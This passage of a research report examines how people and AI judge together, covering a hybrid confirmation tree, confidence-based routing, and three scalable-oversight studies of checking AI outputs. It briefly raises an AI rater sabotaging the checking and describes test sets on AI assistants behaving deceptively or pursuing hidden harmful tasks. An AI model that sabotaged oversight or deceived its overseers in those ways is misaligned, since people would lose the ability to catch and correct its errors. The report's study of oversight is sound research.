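An organisation could avoid some of the extra work by asking people to answer first only when the AI is less reliable than they are, as in the most accurate design that Ma and colleagues tested.

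However, giving a first answer doesn't guarantee that the final one is independent. In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, but they were still less likely to correct the AI when it was much more accurate than they were. The first answers are still useful, because an organisation can use them to measure the opportunity and the risk. The next section discusses another option, which is to show people the evidence the AI found but not its answer.

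### Giving disagreements to a second person

A stricter solution is never to show anyone the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a way to do this for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides.

Let p_H be the accuracy of each person and p_A the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, then

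accuracy = p_H p_A + p_H²(1 − p_A) + (1 − p_H) p_A p_H.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the one who is. The average number of human judgements per case is 1 plus the chance that the first person and the AI disagree. The table applies this to the 80/70 pair.

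| | Accuracy | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 0 |
| One human who sees the AI's answer, as above | 79.8% | 1 |
| Majority of three humans, with the third judging only if the first two disagree | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |

The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two people who agree are right 84.5% of the time (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)). The tree therefore does better than any AI that is right less than 84.5% of the time.

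But people's errors are not independent, and the errors that the two people share matter most here. If φ between the two people is 0.5, they are right only about 75% of the time when they agree, and the tree's accuracy falls to 76.3%, below the AI's alone.

Berger and colleagues tried the tree on six existing sets of human and machine judgements. Two were about diagnosing skin cancer, two about forecasting political events, one about spotting fake videos and one about predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, people had made their judgements without seeing the machine's. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in every set, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also did better than groups of 15 people.

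In all six, however, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone, as the formulas predict once they include correlation. In five of the six, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, even after allowing for chance. The machines were also more accurate than the people, though only slightly in the rearrest data. One of the forecasting sets used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and newer models might well widen the gap.

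The tree is therefore most useful where a human has to approve every decision. For example, hospitals that already have two radiologists read each mammogram could skip much of the second reading. They could also choose which errors to avoid by changing how readily the AI flags a scan. If it flags every scan, two people have to clear a patient, and if it flags none, two people have to agree that something is wrong.

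The tree has not been tested live, and small details could make it fail. For example, if the second person knows what the first person and the AI decided, she is no longer judging independently.

### When losing independence is worth it

People who favour showing the AI's answer can reply that independence is not valuable in itself, and that advice corrects human errors as well as causing them. In the first table, advice corrected 16.8 errors and caused 7. In the experiment with meals, it corrected about 24 errors per hundred questions and caused about 10.

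The reply gets stronger as the AI improves. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 98% of the time and the human 70%, a person who copied every answer would lose 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and gain 29.4. This is clearly better for a patient whose only alternative is an unaided doctor.

This argument is weaker if the organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared such policies in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when they saw that the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. In the best policy, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases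 this way. Seeing the AI's uncertain predictions did no harm here, whereas the radiologists did better without them. In both experiments, the AI's advice added little once each case went to the right judge.

The loss of independence also matters more when several people check the same case. Suppose three people like the one in the first table vote on every case, and their errors are otherwise independent.

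| Out of 100 cases | One person | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall, without advice | 70 | 78.4 |
| Right overall, with advice | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| AI's 20 errors avoided, without advice | 14 | 15.7 |
| AI's 20 errors avoided, with advice | 7 | 5.6 |

Seeing the AI's answer makes the group more accurate overall, and more accurate than the AI. But the group avoids fewer of the AI's errors than one advised person would. Each advised person is right only 35% of the time when the AI is wrong, so the group's vote is right even less often, as it was for the jurors misled by a lying witness. A hospital that wanted the highest average accuracy should show all three people the AI's answer, but if it had hired them to catch the AI's mistakes, it should withhold the answer, since they would catch almost three times as many without it.

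The exchange also depends on the AI staying as accurate as people think it is. The person in the first table is right 91% of the time when the AI is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If she keeps treating its answers the same way, they help her as long as the AI is right more than 62.5% of the time, so even an AI somewhat less accurate than she is would be worth consulting. On an unfamiliar kind of case where the AI is right only half the time, her accuracy would fall to 63%, seven points lower than if she worked alone. To avoid this, she would have to notice that the AI was less accurate on these cases, and someone used to agreeing with it has fewer chances to notice.

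## Three tests on checking the outputs of AI systems

AI developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, use ratings to estimate how often a model is wrong or harmful, and have people review what their systems do in use. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both. Checking is getting harder because outputs are getting longer and more technical.

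A developer could use a second AI to check the first, but the checker is useful only if it catches the first system's errors, and language models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a checker judges 95 of the 100 answers correctly. Half of the wrong answers get through if the checker's five mistakes all fall on them, and none get through if the mistakes all fall on right answers.

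Researchers call the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems "amplified oversight" or "scalable oversight", especially when the systems may be more capable than the people. Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even when an AI rater scores higher than they do. People may catch errors that the AI rater misses. A capable AI rater might also sabotage the checking, and its score on ordinary test questions would then be little help in deciding whether to trust it. And people are by definition more accurate on the "slice" of questions that human preferences define, as Jain and colleagues write in a forum post.

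The experiments in this section test only the first reason. None of them involved an AI rater that was trying to mislead anyone. The argument from preferences is also weaker when a rater has to guess what someone else prefers. In one test by Shi and colleagues, raters saw two chatbot replies and picked the one that the original user had preferred 46% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. (They had not seen the earlier conversation, which may explain some of this.)

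Three studies by overlapping teams tested whether people and AI could check AI outputs better together. Rishub Jain took part in all three and led the second and third. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to work on complementarity. Sampura's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* says the nonprofit has an initial $11 million grant and will first try to build better "judges", meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess an AI's behaviour. The researchers therefore have a stake in showing that complementarity is possible, which makes their mostly disappointing results more believable.

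### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. They used the most common verdict among the remaining runs, and the AI's confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict.

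The researchers also paid 475 people, recruited through the online study website Prolific, to check the sentences without AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the about five people who checked each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives this figure as 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The routing rule used the human majority whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

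| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI was unsure about 280 sentences, 15% of the total, and made nearly half of its errors on them. Its accuracy was 32 points lower on these sentences than on the rest, but people's accuracy was only 11 points lower. Giving these sentences to people corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

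The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Its size may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But a range of other thresholds also produced gains.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about, even though people already judged these better than the AI did. They divided people from the same pool, some of whom had taken part in the first round, into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

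The only help that clearly raised people's accuracy was search results with selected quotations and nothing about what the AI had concluded. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences with this help, with no help, and with a fuller version that added the AI's reasoning and verdict.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
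| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is an estimate from the other two in its row.)

The AI's verdict helped people a lot when it was right and misled them badly when it was wrong, as explanations had in some of the earlier experiments. People who saw only the quotations benefited less when the AI was right, but did no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

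At these rates, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations would be better than showing the quotations alone only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The routing rule mostly leaves those cases to the AI alone. People get the rest, where the AI is least reliable and showing its verdict does the most harm.

Search results without selected quotations didn't change people's accuracy, but they slowed people down more than any other kind of help. Another group saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts. This is a simple version of "debate", a well-known proposal for supervising AI. The arguments neither misled nor helped people. The group had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

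The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from quotations. When the AI was wrong, showing its reasoning and verdict lowered accuracy (p < 0.001). The benefit from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, and quotations were the only one of nine kinds of help to do significantly better than no help. If none of the nine worked, there would still be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual 0.05 test. Quotations alone did significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help.

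Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance on the AI. In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided people did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on them than unaided people did.

### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues next collected enough answers from people who were shown search results and quotations to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using the vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest gave the study's best-known result, an overall accuracy of 91.3%. That was two points higher than sending the 280 sentences to unaided people and 3.6 points higher than using the AI alone.

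Much of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, though. People from all the earlier rounds could take part in this experiment, which means many participants had already practised. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, almost the same as the 75.1% for individuals who had seen the quotations.

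The later round compared people with similar experience.

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| People alone | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People who also saw reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| People who saw all of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, and it helped more than it had at first because the people were better. But the quotations no longer had a measurable benefit, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organisation that chose its form of assistance by testing beginners could therefore be making its experienced staff less accurate.

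### Harder questions of many kinds

Xu and colleagues tried to extend this success to other tasks, using the 952 questions and the small OpenAI model GPT-5-mini from the first section's example. Some questions required searching for facts, and others tested understanding of long stories, logical puzzles or graduate-level science. Three sets of questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The human answers were majority votes of paid participants, who could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so some of these answers may have come partly from AI.

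Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain of four questions out of 952. The study was much too small to rule out luck. Three of the four questions were in the set that required searching for facts. The other was in the science set, where a formatting mistake had put the correct answer first every time, and people chose the first option more often there than in the other sets.

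The AI's confidence shows why the gain was so small.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI (risk) | 266 | 77% |
| Only the humans (opportunity) | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Much of that difference came from questions that nobody could answer, so a rule that gives people the AI's least confident cases will give them many questions that they can't answer either. The difference was just 11 points between the opportunity and risk questions, the only two groups that matter for routing. Xu and colleagues' rule passed only 9 of the 85 opportunity questions to people. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the AI's score by only 0.6 points.

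On the three sets about suspicious behaviour, confidence was no better than chance as a guide, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Yet these sets made up only a fifth of the questions and supplied a third of the opportunity. People tended to notice social pressure and kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and departures from instructions.

Some of these disagreements may reflect flawed labels. In one of the three sets, the label depended on whether an AI agent had succeeded at a hidden harmful task. If the agent tried and failed, a rater who correctly found its behaviour suspicious would be marked wrong.

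### Two candidate answers, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions. One kind of help showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

| Individual accuracy | All 122 | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
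| People with two candidate answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |

People improved by about ten points, which put them level with the AI. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI got right. The smaller gain on questions it got wrong could easily be due to chance, although the second candidate was sometimes correct when the first was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

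This is augmentation, but in the last column, the one relevant to catching the AI's errors, three-quarters of the answers were still wrong.

In the other kind of help, the AI broke each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and then combined all the answers. On average it produced about nine subtasks and left two to the person. This worked fairly well for questions that required looking up several facts in turn. On 20 such questions, the human majority was right 45% of the time alone and 55% with subtasks, compared with 30% for the AI.

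Breaking the task into subtasks failed on all 17 questions about the transcripts of suspicious behaviour. The AI broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the task, so the person might answer questions about gardening when the task was to judge whether the assistant was manipulating someone. On one of the three sets, the AI usually answered all the subtasks itself, with high confidence. A person who sees only the pieces an AI chooses can't notice what it left out.

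### Safety-related tasks

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that resembled overseeing AI and on which both people and AI made many mistakes. They reviewed more than forty existing test sets and chose eight, with 3,957 items in all. The items covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning, fairness, which chatbot replies users preferred, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether an AI was being deceptive.

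The 416 paid participants made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unaided people on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7%, the risk was 15.5% and the oracle ceiling was 78.0%. Gemini's figures were similar. Human and AI errors were more alike than in Xu and colleagues' data, with a φ of 0.41 on the held-out items instead of 0.28, but the opportunity was larger because people were nearly as accurate as the AI.

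These figures don't show how often people could correct an AI in ordinary checking, because the researchers included a task only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. This ensured that the AI made many errors. They rejected one set about finding hidden flaws in code because a model already scored 96%, which left people almost nothing to correct.

The study gives good evidence that a person can be a better partner than a second AI. The φ between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60. On the held-out items, pairing either model with people gave an oracle ceiling of 78% to 79%, while pairing the models with each other gave 75%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

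In the robot tasks, on the more explicit instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. The difference was therefore partly that people were more cautious. As with the radiologist and the missed tumours, setting the AI to refuse more readily might catch some of the same dangers without human help.

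### Why a good opportunity went to waste

The break-even ratio for Sonnet and unaided people was only about 1.2, compared with 3.1 in Xu and colleagues' data, so even a fairly weak signal should have produced a gain.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. For each, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test items. On average, the result was still 0.3 points worse than the better member of the pair alone.

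That average makes routing look slightly worse than it was, because it compares the team with whichever member was better on each test set, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. Across all 3,163 held-out items, a simple rule that followed whichever side agreed more among its own answers scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for people. The team therefore achieved complementarity, but it gained only 0.9 of a possible 12.1 points.

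One reason is that the AI often gave wrong answers consistently. On unsafe robot tasks, there were 39 cases where people unanimously gave the right answer and Sonnet gave the wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. Both sides looked certain, and the rule broke ties in the AI's favour. Three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the useful human corrections on the robot tasks and the two deception sets, compared with only 3% to 4% on the other five sets.

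Elsewhere, the models' stated confidence was somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three people was a weaker guide, at 0.64. Because these signals were weak, some fitted rules never used people's answers. One such rule, for Gemini, always chose the AI's answer and so missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected.

The researchers also tested more elaborate methods on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internal activity they could inspect. They trained programs to predict from that activity whether an answer was right, or whether a person would do better. Some helped on particular test sets, but none helped consistently. In another test, a language model read each question and decided whether the person or the AI should answer it, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found in their data. This method scored about a point lower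 than the AI alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

For some tasks, there may be a better signal than confidence for when to use people's answers instead of the AI's. In the set of 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, judges marked each of four possible answers true or false, and more than nine in ten questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers true and either Sonnet or the people were right, but not both, the people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Using the people's answers whenever Sonnet marked several true would have raised accuracy on this set by about six points, compared with 1.5 for the routing rules based on confidence. However, the researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, and telling Sonnet that most questions had one true answer might have fixed the same errors without people's help.

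### Help that removed the corrections

The two kinds of help were based on those Xu and colleagues tested. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how the accuracy of the three-person vote changed.

| Kind of help | All items | Items that AI got wrong | Items that AI got right |
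|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 7.3 points higher |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 11.5 points higher |

Overall accuracy changed little, but people who had help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's candidates, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7%, so even perfect routing would have gained much less.

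Hiding the order and the confidence did not stop people from following Sonnet's first choice. On one of the deception sets, when that choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

Candidate answers lowered people's accuracy the most, by 26 points, on questions that required searching for facts. The assistant had no access to a search engine, and many people may have accepted one of its guesses instead of looking up the answer. In the study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, the AI did the searching and left the conclusion to the person. Shi and colleagues recommend trying that approach on their tasks but did not test it.

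One example shows how the help misled people and how uncertain the "right" answers can be. A user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to pick the reply the user had preferred. One reply ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a film the user had seen. The user had preferred this reply, and all three people without help picked it. With either kind of help, the AI objected that the film was irrelevant, and all six people who saw this objection picked the other reply. But neither the people nor the AI could see the earlier conversation, where the user may well have mentioned the film.

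These comparisons are weaker than those in a proper experiment. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the people in one condition may simply have been better at the task. On the robot tasks, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 43 worked with subtasks.

At first, the researchers' program discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers on the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers from people with subtasks. Fixing this removed most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that set. Differences of a point or two in overall accuracy are therefore hard to trust, but data processing is unlikely to explain a fall of about 15 points on the AI's errors for two kinds of help and two models.

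### Why routing worked best for facts

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fact-checking | Mixed | Mixed, safety-related |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Gain from routing to unaided people | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points on held-out items |
| How researchers measured AI confidence | Agreement among about 33 runs | Asking the AI | Several ways, including agreement among five runs |

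The fact-checking study had a set of cases on which the AI did badly and people did reasonably well, and the AI's confidence showed which cases they were, though the study had neither the most accurate AI relative to people nor the largest known opportunity. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 38% of the low-confidence questions and people on 35%, so sending all those questions to people would have gained nothing.

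The ability to search probably explains much of this difference. A person who doesn't know a fact can often look it up, even if an AI has searched and found conflicting evidence, but someone who can't follow a graduate-level chemistry problem is unlikely to solve it by browsing for an hour. The results on factual questions in the other two studies support this explanation. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% in Xu and colleagues' study, and from 81.2% to as much as 86.2% in Shi and colleagues' study with Sonnet. When Shi and colleagues used Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points.

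The mix of tasks also made confidence harder to use. Jain and colleagues used an AI trained for a single task, with a threshold chosen for that task. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several tasks together and applied it to all eight. A confidence of 80% might mean a 90% chance of being right about a fact but only 60% about deception. Rescaling made the average across tasks look accurate, but within a typical task the AI's confidence was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points.

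The confidence measure may also have mattered. Agreement among 33 runs distinguishes a slight preference for an answer from a strong one, while agreement among five runs is a much cruder measure. But more runs wouldn't help on cases where the AI gives the same wrong answer every time. No study varied the task, the search tools and the confidence measure separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

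All three studies used paid members of the public, which limits their findings. Xu and colleagues point out that specialists might do much better on some questions, such as those in graduate-level science. Specialists would probably increase the opportunity for a human and an AI together to judge better than either alone, and might be harder to mislead. The results from practised fact-checkers suggest that specialists would also need different help.

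More capable models than those tested are now available, and a better AI could remove the small gain from routing. In the first fact-checking round, people beat the AI by 11 points on the 280 difficult sentences. An AI that got 30 more of these right would match people there, and its overall accuracy would rise only from 87.7% to 89.3%. People could then improve the results only if the new AI was unsure about other sentences that they could judge better. Finding out would require a trusted set of correct answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI raters approach the level of the experts who supply the answers.
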